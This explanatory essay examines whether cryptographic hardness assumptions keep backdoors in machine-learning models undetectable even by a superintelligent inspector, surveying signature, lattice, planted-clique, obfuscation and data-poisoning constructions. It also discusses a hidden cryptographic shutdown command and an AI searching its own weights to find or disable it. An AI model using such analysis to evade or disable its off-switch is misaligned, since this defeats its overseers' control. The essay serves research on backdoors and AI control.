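# Whether cryptographic hardness assumptions bind a superintelligent inspector of AI models

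## Planters, inspectors and what "undetectable" means

A backdoor in an AI model is hidden behaviour that anyone with a secret key can trigger. The planter is someone who trains the model, or helps to train it, and may have put a backdoor in it. The inspector examines the model and decides whether to trust it. Since 2022 cryptographers have proved, for several kinds of model, that no efficient inspector can reliably tell a backdoored model from a clean one. Most of these proofs depend on hardness assumptions, which are unproved claims that no efficient algorithm solves a particular mathematical problem. Much of the evidence for these claims is that able people have tried for a long time to solve the problems and failed. An inspector far more capable than any person might succeed, so it is unclear whether the proofs' conclusions hold for such an inspector.

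### Three settings

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which started this line of work, opens with a bank that hires a training company, Snoogle, to build a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The bank can easily check accuracy by running the classifier on held-back applications, but such tests reveal little about inputs that almost never turn up. Snoogle could have built the classifier so that a tiny change to an application, such as in the last digits of the requested amount, always produces approval, and could then sell customers the method. How closely the bank can inspect the classifier depends on why it outsourced the work. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* distinguishes a client without expertise, who can only test the finished product, from one who lacks only the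 hardware, and so dictates the design and training procedure and studies the result in detail.

Two AI systems with different goals could take the place of the bank and its supplier. They might settle a conflict by training a successor to serve both and handing their resources over to it. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) analysed how such a machine should weigh two players' interests over time, assuming that both have common knowledge of their situation. A backdoor would destroy that common knowledge, because only one player would know of a command that makes the successor serve that player's goals. Each system is planter and inspector at once, and both may be far more capable than any human.

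People can also do the planting. In his October 2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagined a model that shuts itself off when given the instruction ROSEBUD456. The trainers would hide the instruction in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does, so well that the model could not find it in less than astronomical time. Aaronson had already proposed a "cryptographic off-switch" in a 2022 lecture, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. An AI could not remove the switch without rebuilding itself from scratch, even if it suspected the switch was there.

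The inspectors in these stories need different things. The bank only needs to know whether the model has a backdoor, because it can refuse a model it believes is backdoored. The same is true of the two AI systems, which can call off their deal. An AI that already assumes its makers gave it an off-switch gains nothing from that answer. It needs the command that triggers the switch, or a way to disable the switch.

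### Backdoors, keys and triggers

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of procedures. The first trains a classifier and returns it with a key. The second uses the key to alter any input slightly so that the classifier gives the opposite answer. The altered input is a trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a backdoor more narrowly. The trigger is a single randomly chosen input, and the attacker must change the model's answer on it while leaving the answers on almost all other inputs the same. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), the key is instead used to turn any input into a quite different one that the model maps to nearly the same output. A system that compares faces or files by such outputs would then report a false match.

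An inspector with black-box access can only run the model on inputs and observe the outputs. One with white-box access has the whole model, including its weights. Some of the security literature uses these terms for what the attacker can see, but here they always describe the inspector's access. Goldwasser and colleagues give the deliberately crude example of a network with a separate secret check attached to it. Any given input passes the check with probability 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the length of the planter's secret in bits. With n = 40, an inspector who tries a million inputs has less than one chance in a million of finding a trigger. An inspector with white-box access sees the check at once and can read the secret from it.

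That crude backdoor also lacks a property called non-replicability. A backdoor is non-replicable if nobody without the key can make a new trigger, even after seeing others. The formal definition compares an attacker who can request triggers for inputs of its choice with one who sees only the model. The backdoor is non-replicable if the requests give the first attacker practically no help in producing a new trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues chose a comparison because ordinary classifiers already have adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that fool the model in ways nobody planned, so a requirement that attackers find none would be impossible to meet.

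A backdoor can be hidden and still be replicable. One of the white-box constructions in the same paper adds the same key to every input, so anyone who has one original input and its altered version can find the key by subtracting one from the other. Snoogle's first customer could do this and become a competitor.

### Two meanings of "undetectable"

Suppose someone flips a fair coin to decide whether to give the inspector a clean model or a backdoored one, then asks which it is. The inspector's advantage is the probability that it answers "backdoored" when the model is backdoored, minus the probability that it answers "backdoored" when the model is clean. Blind guessing has advantage 0 and perfect detection has advantage 1. An inspector with an advantage of 0.01 is right 50.5 per cent of the time.

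A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every inspector that runs in polynomial time has negligible advantage. "Polynomial time" and "negligible" are defined in terms of the security parameter n, a number such as a key length that the planter can raise to make attacks require more computation. An inspector runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of n, such as 1/n² or 1/n¹⁰⁰.

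Suppose an inspector can only guess n-bit keys and has time for n³ guesses. At n = 20 it makes 8,000 guesses among about a million keys and succeeds 0.8 per cent of the time. Its chance falls to about 6 in 100 million at n = 40 and about 6 in 10³³ at n = 128, which makes it negligible. An advantage of 1/n² would not be negligible. At n = 128 it is only 1 in 16,384, which is of little use to a bank, but the definition would still not be met. This arithmetic covers only guessing. To extend the result to every polynomial-time method, the planter needs a hardness assumption.

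Statistical undetectability concerns the models themselves and sets no limit on the inspector's computing power. Training involves chance, so a training procedure produces a distribution of models. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they assign to each outcome. Suppose that honest training produces one of four models, A, B, C and D, with probability 0.25 each, and that the planter's procedure produces them with probabilities 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24. The differences are 0.01, 0, 0 and 0.01, so the distance is 0.01. The best possible inspector answers "backdoored" when it sees A and "clean" when it sees D, and guesses on the other two, which gives it an advantage of 0.01. More computing power cannot increase this advantage, because the model contains no further information about which procedure produced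 it.

The "statistical" guarantee is in one respect the weaker of the two, because it allows an inspector an advantage that is small but not negligible in the cryptographers' sense. Bogdanov and colleagues prove a distance of roughly √(m/n), where the network's first layer compresses n input numbers into m. (Their n is a size of the network, though it also grows as the planter scales the construction up.) With m = 100 and n = 1,000,000, the distance is about 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They also show that an efficient inspector can achieve an advantage of about that order. A negligible advantage stays negligible over any polynomial number of models, but here the bound on the advantage grows significantly with the number of models. If a planter delivers a hundred independently trained models, each at distance 0.01 from honest ones, the guarantee limits the inspector's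 advantage over the whole batch only to at most 1, which is no limit because an advantage can never exceed 1.

Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that an inspector with unlimited time would find the planted key by exhaustive search. But finding such a key is almost no evidence that somebody planted it, because honestly trained networks of the same design contain vectors that work just as well by chance. No efficient algorithm can find either kind if the hardness assumption holds. Even with unlimited time, a bank could not prove that its supplier had planted a key, though an inspector who wanted a working trigger could find one.

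### The mathematics that does the hiding

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert. For example, multiplying 89 by 97 is quick, but recovering the two factors from 8,633 takes longer, and the gap widens quickly as the primes grow. Formally, if someone picks a random input and publishes the function's output, every efficient algorithm must have only a negligible chance of finding any input that gives that output. Nobody has proved that such a function exists. Multiplication of primes is a candidate only against conventional computers, since a large quantum computer could factor efficiently. Most cryptography needs at least one-way functions, so an inspector able to invert all of them could break most cryptography as well as find backdoors.

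A digital signature is a tag that only the holder of a private key can make and anyone can check with the matching public key. The usual security requirement is that a forger who has obtained valid signatures on any messages of its choice still cannot produce a new one. Any one-way function is enough to build such a scheme. Signatures suit a planter because being able to check a signature doesn't enable anyone to make one. A model can carry the public key and react to a valid signature in its input, while the planter keeps the private key.

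Learning with errors, or LWE, is the problem of recovering a secret from noisy linear equations. Oded Regev, who introduced LWE in 2005, gives a toy instance with four unknowns in his survey *The Learning with Errors Problem*. All arithmetic is modulo 17, so only the remainder after division by 17 counts. The solver sees the left-hand column below and knows that each equation's right-hand side is off by at most 1. The secret is (0, 13, 9, 11).

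| Equation the solver sees | Exact value | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 14s₁ + 15s₂ + 5s₃ + 2s₄ ≈ 8 | 7 | +1 |
| 13s₁ + 14s₂ + 14s₃ + 6s₄ ≈ 16 | 0 | −1 |
| 6s₁ + 10s₂ + 13s₃ + 1s₄ ≈ 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 10s₁ + 4s₂ + 12s₃ + 16s₄ ≈ 12 | 13 | −1 |
| 9s₁ + 5s₂ + 9s₃ + 6s₄ ≈ 9 | 8 | +1 |
| 3s₁ + 6s₂ + 4s₃ + 5s₄ ≈ 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 6s₁ + 7s₂ + 16s₃ + 2s₄ ≈ 3 | 2 | +1 |

Without the errors, four of these equations would be enough to find the secret by the elimination method taught in school. The errors make that method fail. To remove s₁ from the top two equations, a solver multiplies the first by 13 and the second by 14, then subtracts. The errors of +1 and −1 become 13 + 14 = 27, which is 10 modulo 17. The solver knew that each original error was −1, 0 or +1, but the error in the new equation could be any of nine values out of seventeen. After a few more steps, the equation is almost useless.

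In the toy case the solver can try all 17⁴ = 83,521 candidates and keep the one that fits. With 400 unknowns there would be about 10⁴⁹² candidates. There are faster attacks than trying every candidate, but confidence in LWE comes partly from a reduction, a proof that a method for solving one problem could be used to solve another. Here an efficient LWE solver would yield efficient algorithms for hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Regev also describes a reduction that matters more to an inspector. It shows that anyone who can tell LWE equations from random numbers can also recover the secret.

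A model inspector has a similar task, which is to decide whether some numbers are random or only look random. The continuous version of LWE, called CLWE, uses real numbers and so fits neural networks better. Quanta Magazine compares honest random weights to a fuzzy ball in many dimensions, and CLWE weights to a stack of pancakes whose layers are visible from only one direction, which is the key.

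Many practical schemes use structured lattices, which have extra algebraic symmetry. In the variant Regev describes, each block of equations follows from its first one by shifting the coefficients and changing some signs, which cuts a key from about n² numbers to about n. Unstructured lattices are slower to work with. Regev raised the possibility early on that the symmetric problems are easier to solve.

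The security parameter determines how much computation an attack takes. In LibreTexts' *What Qualifies as a "Computationally Infeasible" Attack?*, the cryptographer Mike Rosulek converts amounts of computation into dollars at 2018 cloud-computing prices. Running 2⁵⁰ processor cycles costs about as much as a cup of coffee, 2⁶⁵ about $130,000 and 2⁸⁵ about $140 billion. Running 2⁹⁹ costs around $2 quadrillion, which is Rosulek's estimate of all human economic activity since 300,000 BC. Each further bit of key length doubles the work of trying every key, while the honest user's work grows only slowly. Polynomial time is a rough stand-in for "feasible", as Rosulek admits, because an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient even though it is impractical to run.

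### Three inspectors behind one word

In the 2022 lecture, Aaronson describes an objection that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, makes to every safety proposal, which is that the AI will be smarter than that. How strong this objection is against a cryptographic backdoor depends on what "smarter" means. A superintelligent inspector might have more computing power than people, better algorithms, or (in some loose uses of the word) no limits at all.

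More computing power alone helps the inspector little. A million times more hardware offsets only about 20 bits of key length. If the best attack on a 128-bit key is to try every possible key, the inspector still faces the equivalent of 2¹⁰⁸ steps at the old prices, which would cost about 500 times Rosulek's figure for all economic activity to date. The planter can cancel the gain by adding 20 bits to the key, but only before handing over the model. The inspector can then keep a copy and wait for cheaper machines.

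The standard definition of a scheme's insecurity already accounts for better algorithms. *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (2013) defines insecurity as the maximum probability of breaking the scheme over all algorithms whose resource use stays within some limit C, including algorithms nobody has thought of. A true hardness assumption therefore covers even an arbitrarily intelligent inspector with limited resources, because there is no attack within that limit for it to discover. If the assumption is false, such an attack already exists, and the proof gives no protection against an inspector who knows it.

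Not every new algorithm refutes an assumption. One that halves the exponent reduces the attack on a 128-bit key to 2⁶⁴ steps, which would cost about $65,000 at Rosulek's prices, but a planter who hears of it in time can double the key length. Regev's survey records a milder advance on LWE, from attacks that take about 2 to the power n log n steps to attacks that take about 2 to the power n, ignoring constants in the exponent. The problem stayed exponentially hard. An attack in n³ steps would refute the assumption. At n = 128 it would need about two million steps, which take less than a thousandth of a second on one processor. Doubling n would make the attack only eight times slower, so the planter could not restore security by increasing n.

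Proofs about efficient inspectors don't apply to an inspector with unlimited computing power, even if the hardness assumption is true, because it can try every key. (A few schemes survive exhaustive search, such as the one-time pad, which uses a fresh random key as long as the message.) Christiano and colleagues study a game in which the defender sees one input and must say whether it is the backdoor's trigger, and they analyze unlimited and efficient defenders separately. If the model is equivalent to a circuit of moderate size and the backdoor changes few enough answers, an unlimited defender almost always wins. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can match this.

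No physical machine has unlimited computing power, however intelligent it is. The unlimited inspector still matters because a guarantee against it also holds against the other two, even if the hardness assumptions fail. A small total variation distance provides such a guarantee, but only on whether anyone planted a backdoor.

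## What each proof of undetectability assumes

Most proofs that a backdoor is undetectable are reductions. They show that any inspector able to detect the backdoor could be used to solve a problem that researchers believe is hard. The problem and the evidence for its hardness differ from proof to proof, so a very capable inspector might detect some of these backdoors and not others.

### Signatures and black-box access

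The first theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues covers the widest range of models and assumes the least. It applies to any classifier, however trained, whose inputs have room for a digital signature, but it assumes the inspector has only black-box access. The backdoored model gives the same answers as the original except on inputs that contain a valid signature.

Suppose an inspector could tell the two models apart with an advantage of 0.01. Their answers differ only on validly signed inputs, so the inspector must submit such an input in at least one run in a hundred. The backdoored model contains only the public key, so a forger could build a copy, run the inspector on it and check each query for a valid signature. The forger would obtain one in at least one run in a hundred, far more often than a secure signature scheme allows.

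Goldwasser and two colleagues built the first signature scheme with a fully rigorous security proof in 1988, according to Quanta Magazine (2023). Signature schemes can be built from any one-way function, so the planter can choose among many, and an advance that breaks one family may leave the others intact. Ruling out this kind of backdoor altogether would require showing that one-way functions do not exist. An inspector with a particular model has an easier task, because it needs to break only the scheme used in that model.

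An inspector with white-box access, who can read the weights, may well notice the routine that checks signatures, because Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it. They show that a four-layer network can carry out the check for one lattice-based scheme, which looks more natural, but they could not prove that this version is undetectable. Finding a trigger is still as hard as forging a signature, even for someone who can read the whole model. A bank with white-box access could therefore reject the classifier, while an AI searching its own weights for a shutdown command might find the signature check but still not the command.

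### From random features to lattices

The second theorem gives the inspector white-box access but covers a much narrower class of models. It applies to networks trained with random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. These networks have one hidden layer, in which each unit computes the cosine of a weighted sum of the inputs. The trainer draws that layer's weights at random from a bell curve and trains only the weights of the output layer.

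The planter follows this procedure exactly, on the agreed data, and cheats only when generating the random numbers. A client might demand proof that the supplier ran the right program on the right data. That proof would be no help unless it also covered the source of the random numbers. The inspector may see the weights, the training data and the random numbers themselves, and the theorem still holds if certain lattice problems are hard. The argument has three steps:

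1. Suppose someone has a batch of numbers and wants to know whether they are honest noise or the layered "pancakes" of CLWE. They can use the numbers as the first layer of a network, finish the training and give the result to the inspector. An inspector that recognises backdoored networks therefore also recognises pancakes.
2. Anyone who can recognise pancakes can solve CLWE. This step and the one before it need only an ordinary computer.
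3. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that an efficient CLWE solver would give an efficient quantum algorithm for two problems about lattices.

One of the lattice problems is to decide whether the shortest non-zero vector in a lattice is below a given length or longer than that length by a large factor. The other is to find a full set of linearly independent lattice vectors that are all nearly as short as possible. In both, the allowed approximation factor grows polynomially with the lattice's dimension.

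These lattice problems are worst-case problems, so a solver has to succeed on every lattice. CLWE instances are random, and random instances of a hard problem can be easy. The third step rules this out, because a method that solved random CLWE instances would also solve the hardest lattices. The assumption also concerns arbitrary lattices, so an attack that exploits the symmetry of structured lattices would not refute it.

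The inspector may run on conventional hardware, but the resulting lattice algorithm needs a quantum computer. To get any guarantee from this chain of reductions, the planter must therefore assume that at least one of the two lattice problems is hard even for quantum computers.

Goldwasser and colleagues also cite earlier proofs, which need no unproved assumption, that methods based on statistical averages cannot efficiently distinguish closely related distributions from noise. These proofs cover many of the techniques people use to look for backdoors, but they would not apply to an inspector that invented a different kind of method.

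### Christ and Gunn's objection

Bogdanov and colleagues report a flaw in the CLWE construction that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out. An efficient user without the key can produce stronger adversarial examples than the key holder can. Bogdanov and colleagues measure a backdoor's strength by comparing the best result an efficient outsider can achieve with the key holder's result. A strength above 1 means the key gives its holder an ability no efficient outsider has. The CLWE backdoor's strength is below 1. In his talk, Aaronson mentioned "technical issues" with the 2022 paper, crediting Gunn, Christ and Neekon Vafa, and thought more work was needed to clarify the situation.

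The 2022 paper had suggested the opposite. For inputs with d coordinates, it compared the key's small change with the change of about √d that natural adversarial examples require. Lecture notes from MIT make a similar comparison. But √d is an upper limit from a general theorem about classifiers, and a particular kind of network may have much closer adversarial examples.

Bogdanov and colleagues do not describe the outsider's method, but the formula for these networks suggests why one could exist. The planter's key moves an input by a distance of at least 2. Moving it by only 1 in a random direction typically shifts each hidden unit's cosine by a large part of a cycle, which could easily change the answer.

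The proof of undetectability still holds, because it depends only on whether the inspector can recognise the planted weights and not on whether the key is useful. But the claim that the key gives the planter a special power fails. A planter could train the network honestly and then use the outsider's method. Because this involves no tampering, no inspector could detect it, however powerful.

The outsider's method must also work about equally well on clean networks. Otherwise, trying it would be an efficient test for the backdoor, which the theorem rules out under its assumption. Networks of this type therefore have the weakness with or without a backdoor, and a bank that cares about manipulation should refuse such a classifier even from an honest supplier.

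### Planted cliques

The third theorem also assumes white-box access and a random first layer, but its classifier uses ReLUs instead of cosines. A ReLU is a common unit that outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. The classifier compares the average output of these units with a threshold. To detect the backdoor, an inspector has to notice that the weights vary slightly too much in one direction that involves only a few of the inputs. Statisticians call this problem sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA.

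The evidence that sparse PCA is hard comes from another problem, planted clique. In an example with a million people, a coin toss decides whether each pair know each other. Someone may then have picked 100 of them and introduced them all to one another. The task is to decide from the list of acquaintances whether this happened. Chance alone produces groups of mutual acquaintances with fewer than about 40 members, so searching every possible group would give the answer. The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can detect the planted group when it is much smaller than the square root of the population, which is 1,000 in this example.

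The planted-clique assumption has less support than the lattice one. Nobody has shown that solving random planted-clique instances would solve a worst-case problem like those behind the lattice assumption. Searching through small groups of vertices also finds the clique in about n to the power log n steps, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. A proof based on planted clique therefore cannot guarantee that detection takes longer.

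The theorem is also less developed. Goldwasser and colleagues only sketch the proof, and their backdoor works in one direction, so it could turn a refusal into an approval but not the reverse. Their stated limits also appear too loose, since they allow the hidden direction to involve up to √d of the d inputs and the extra variance in that direction to be a constant.

Suppose a network has a million inputs and a million hidden units, and the planter adds an extra variance of 1 along a hidden direction spread evenly over 100 inputs. The weights on each of those 100 inputs then have a variance of 1.01 instead of 1. With a million weights per input, the standard error of the measured variance is about 0.0014, so the excess is about seven standard errors. An inspector could find it by measuring the variance for each input separately. To avoid this, the planter would have to make the extra variance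 much smaller, and the sketch implies that triggers would then need larger changes to the input.

### Obfuscated networks

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but its code is hard to understand. Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees that if two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently tell which of the two a piece of obfuscated code came from.

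Goldwasser and colleagues considered this tool in 2022 and judged its guarantee too weak for white-box undetectability. One obstacle is that a scrambled network looks nothing like one that comes straight from training. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues avoided this obstacle by assuming that honest suppliers scramble their networks too, as a company might do to protect trade secrets or private training data. The inspector then has to tell a scrambled clean network from a scrambled backdoored one.

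Under this condition, they prove that a planter can insert a white-box undetectable and non-replicable backdoor into a network produced by any training method. The 2022 paper had left open whether a backdoor could have both properties. The proof relies on one-way functions as well as obfuscation, because the clean and backdoored models give different outputs on some inputs.

The proof compares the clean and backdoored models with an imaginary third model, whose backdoor no input can trigger. This third model behaves exactly like the clean one, so an inspector who told those two apart would have broken the obfuscator. It differs from the real backdoored model only in a stored string of bits, which is truly random in the third model but comes from a pseudorandom generator in the real one. Such a generator stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random. An inspector who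 noticed this difference would have broken the generator, which can be built from any one-way function.

Kalavasis and colleagues also explain why a problem that is hard only in the worst case is not enough to hide a backdoor. A planter might hide the backdoor behind a logical formula and rely on it being hard to decide whether anything satisfies the formula, a problem called SAT. But P ≠ NP would mean only that no efficient algorithm solves SAT for every formula. An efficient algorithm might still solve it for almost all the formulas that a planter could generate. The planter needs a problem whose random instances are hard, so even a proof that P ≠ NP would not establish that undetectable backdoors exist.

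Confidence in obfuscation depends on how one builds it. In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai gave a construction based on four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied:

- LWE is hard.
- A related problem with noisy equations, called learning parity with noise, is hard.
- Secure pseudorandom generators exist in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits.
- A certain problem is hard in groups that have pairings, which are special maps used in elliptic-curve cryptography.

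A large quantum computer could break the pairing-based assumption. Some other constructions avoid pairings but need newer assumptions about lattices. Bogdanov and colleagues consider obfuscation-based backdoors far from practical.

### Ranking the assumptions

Known implications between the assumptions determine only part of the ranking. If any of the other assumptions is true, one-way functions exist, so their existence is the weakest assumption. Nobody knows whether lattice hardness implies planted-clique hardness, or the reverse. The table places lattices earlier because of the worst-case reduction and because researchers have examined such assumptions extensively as a result of the effort to standardise quantum-resistant cryptography, as Bogdanov and colleagues note. Obfuscation comes last because the best-supported construction needs several assumptions at once.

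The last column covers the case where someone proves public-key encryption impossible. Public-key encryption lets people send each other secrets without agreeing on a key beforehand. Digital signatures also use public keys, but they can be built from one-way functions alone, and nobody knows how to build public-key encryption that way.

| Assumption, weakest first | Models and access | What a successful inspector would have achieved | If public-key encryption is impossible |
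|---|---|---|---|
| One-way functions exist | Any classifier, black-box | Forged a signature | Could survive |
| Worst-case lattice problems are hard for quantum computers | Random Fourier features, white-box | Solved CLWE, and with it two problems on every lattice, given a quantum computer | Fails |
| Planted clique is hard | Random ReLU networks, white-box | Solved sparse PCA, and with it planted clique | Could survive |
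| One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist | Any network whose honest version is also obfuscated, white-box | Broken a one-way function or the obfuscator | Fails |

The lattice assumption fails in this scenario because Regev showed how to build public-key encryption from LWE. Cryptographers can also build public-key encryption from one-way functions and obfuscation together, so those two could not both exist. Of the white-box theorems in the table, only the one based on planted clique might still hold, and it has the least complete proof. The table omits the statistical guarantee of Bogdanov and colleagues because that guarantee needs no hardness assumption to hide the planting.

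### How far the theorems reach

All four theorems are asymptotic. They describe what happens as the security parameter grows, not how long an inspector would need for a network of a given size. The CLWE theorem shows how much this can matter. To keep the change to an input small, the planter restricts the key to a few coordinates. With a million inputs, the key might use about 1,000 of them (the square root) or only about 100 (the cube root), and the underlying lattice problem has roughly that many dimensions. Both choices satisfy the theorem, because both grow as a fixed root of the number of inputs, but the 100-dimensional problem would be much easier for a real inspector to solve.

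The proofs also cover narrow classes of models. The white-box theorems of 2022 apply only to networks with one hidden layer, and the paper describes its random-feature construction as a proof of concept. Practitioners usually start with random weights and then train all the layers, and the paper leaves open whether such a backdoor can survive that training. Bogdanov and colleagues mention two papers from 2026 that move closer to practice. One uses sparse PCA to hide backdoors in already trained image classifiers. The other reports experiments in which its backdoors in modern classifiers withstood several defences.

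Kalavasis and colleagues extend their result to language models, but they still need obfuscation, as well as a way to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. None of the four theorems establishes white-box undetectability for a language model that its developer trains in the usual way and releases without obfuscation.

### Backdoors planted through training data

Most research on backdoors in language models considers a different method, adding poisoned examples to the training data. The planter pairs some inputs, the triggers, with a chosen response, and the model learns when to give it. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such a backdoor cannot have the kind of protection that cryptography gives a signature.

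In this argument, the planter's training run counts as learning a rule from examples. Suppose the planter uses 10,000 labelled examples, and the resulting model responds to 95 per cent of new triggers and wrongly responds to 3 per cent of other inputs. An inspector with 10,000 labelled examples from the same source can run the same training, expect a similar model, and use it to tell triggers from other inputs. So if poisoning can install a rule, an inspector can learn it from no more examples than the planter used. Poisoning also cannot install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn.

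This result needs no hardness assumption, and a secret key does not help the planter. If the key is part of the input, an inspector with white-box access can read it. If the key is in the weights, it got there only through the labels, so the same argument applies. The result does not cover the 2022 backdoors, because their planters modify the model directly or tamper with the random numbers used in training.

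Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the planter's models classified new lists with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the inspector's reconstructions reached 85 to 93 per cent. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, and is therefore related to LWE. The planter's models and the inspector's reconstructions both scored between 48 and 51 per cent, and guessing would give 50. The planter's models had memorised many of their training examples without learning the rule.

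The second version is weaker evidence about hardness than it may seem. Sixteen numbers are too few for cryptographic security, and Kaneko attributes the failure to the limits of gradient-based training, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps. The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning could not install the rule, but another efficient method might succeed.

Kaneko also tested three backdoor attacks from earlier research. The planter's average accuracy ranged from 79 to 90 per cent and the inspector's from 80 to 88 per cent.

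In all these tests the inspector received correctly labelled examples, which may be hard to get in practice. Kaneko tested an inspector without these labels on triggers that required several secret strings to appear together. An existing tool proposed likely triggers, and the inspector labelled them by watching how the backdoored model responded. For one or two strings, this worked as well as having the correct labels. For three to eight, the inspector needed more examples, and for ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

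The theorem concerns only reconstructing the rule from examples. It does not show that an inspector can detect a backdoor without examples, or find a first trigger. If trainers had taught a model Aaronson's shutdown command with labelled examples, someone with enough examples of the command in use could learn to recognise it. But a model that had never received the command would have no such examples.

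## The view that hardness binds every inspector with finite resources

On one view, an inspector's intelligence makes no difference to these proofs, because each proof covers every efficient way of inspecting a model, including any that a superintelligence would invent. Goldwasser and colleagues write that no detection algorithm "will ever" tell their white-box backdoored classifiers from honestly trained ones without breaking lattice-based cryptography or refuting the planted-clique conjecture.

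They extend the argument to defences. Suppose somebody invents a training method whose classifiers have no adversarial examples. A planter with an undetectable backdoor for that method could produce a classifier that looks the same to every efficient inspector but has an adversarial example for every input. An efficient test that certified robustness would have to pass the honest classifier and fail the backdoored one. That would detect the backdoor, so no such test can exist if the backdoor is undetectable. When the inspector has only black-box access, the signature theorem supplies a backdoor for any training method, including future ones.

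According to Quanta Magazine, the invisibility of these backdoors is as certain as the security of modern encryption. If so, anyone who expects a superintelligence to detect them should also expect it to break encryption. The comparison works best for the signature backdoor, which requires only that one-way functions exist. The ReLU backdoor relies on the hardness of the planted clique problem, which widely used encryption does not depend on, so an inspector could detect that backdoor without breaking encryption.

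### The inspector as an algorithm

A reduction treats the inspector as a black box and uses only its verdict. In the proof for random Fourier features, a method too complicated for any human to follow would therefore solve CLWE just as well as a simple one.

A hardness assumption applies to all the steps a system takes, including those it spends discovering an algorithm. Suppose a superintelligent system studies lattices for 2⁸⁰ steps, discovers a new algorithm and then needs only 2⁴⁰ steps to apply it to a model. The discovery and the application together form one program, which takes slightly more than 2⁸⁰ steps. If no program can solve the problem in fewer than 2¹²⁸ steps, the system cannot have done this. Anything the system knew beforehand counts as part of the program, and the usual assumptions cover programs with any stored information of reasonable length.

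Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory, defends a general version of the view in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay on the website of the investment firm Pebblebed. Adams argues that computer science has no definition of intelligence from which to derive the limits of a superintelligence, but does have a theory of hardness. The theory classifies a problem by the best possible method of solving it, regardless of the details of the machine or who devises the method. Adams concludes that people who want to constrain AI systems should build the constraints out of hard problems, as cryptographers do. Adams also expects such systems to encounter many hard problems that nobody deliberately put in their way.

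The essay's examples include finding the shortest tour of a list of cities and finding values that make a logical formula true. These problems are NP-complete, which means roughly that checking an answer is quick but nobody knows an efficient method that always finds one. As Kalavasis and colleagues explained, that kind of hardness is not enough to hide a backdoor. Some large instances of NP-complete problems can still be solved. By 2006, for example, David Applegate and colleagues had proved that a particular tour of 85,900 points was the shortest possible.

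Around 2016, in a debate with the writer Gwern, a forum commenter who studies complexity theory, lazygraduatestudent, made the narrower claim that people could stop a superintelligence from reading their messages, given plausible cryptographic assumptions. The commenter imagined two purpose-built devices, joined by a wire, that can run only a text editor and RSA encryption. To read the messages, an AI would have to break RSA or get hold of a device. Gwern agreed that an AI could not try every key of a modern cipher but expected it to go around the cryptography, for example by sending a drone to record the sound of someone typing. The commenter replied that an AI that needs physical access is not omnipotent and that people would know what to guard.

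RSA was a poor example because a large quantum computer could break it, but the argument works with any sound scheme. Gwern's objection also applies to backdoors, because the theorems cover only an inspector that works from the model alone. An inspector that broke into the planter's computers, or persuaded an employee to hand over the key, would not need to solve a lattice problem.

lazygraduatestudent also discussed the game of Go. Working out who wins from a random position is probably beyond any machine, perhaps even a quantum computer the size of the galaxy. An AI doesn't need to do that to beat people, because they find the task just as hard. Cryptography is different, because its problems are hard for only one side. A planter chooses the secret first and builds the lattice problem around it, so only the inspector has to solve anything.

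### What extra computing power buys

The fastest known attacks on lattices use a method called sieving. The attacker collects a very large list of long lattice vectors and subtracts pairs that point in nearly the same direction. Each difference is a shorter vector in the same lattice, and after many rounds the attacker finds the shortest vector. In an n-dimensional lattice, this takes about 2 to the power 0.292n steps and a list of about 2 to the power 0.208n vectors, ignoring factors that grow more slowly.

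Suppose an inspector has 2⁶⁰ (about a billion billion) times as much computing power as the planter expected, which would be sixty years of progress if computing power doubled every year. To cancel the advantage, the planter needs to add 60/0.292, or about 205, dimensions to the lattice. A lattice of 438 dimensions, where the attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, would have to grow to 643. A secret key for an unstructured lattice scheme typically comes with a table of about n² public numbers, where n is the number of dimensions, so the table roughly doubles in size while the attack takes a billion billion times as many steps. The inspector would also need more than six trillion times as much memory, because its list would grow to about 10⁴⁰ vectors.

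In the CLWE backdoor, the lattice has roughly as many dimensions as the key has coordinates, so adding 205 dimensions means the triggers must alter about 205 more of the model's inputs. A planter who wants very small changes may not be able to add that many. With a key of only 100 coordinates, the formula gives about 2²⁹ steps, which a laptop can easily run. The lattice problems behind the theorem also require only approximately shortest vectors, which take less work to find than the formula implies, though the known attacks are still exponential.

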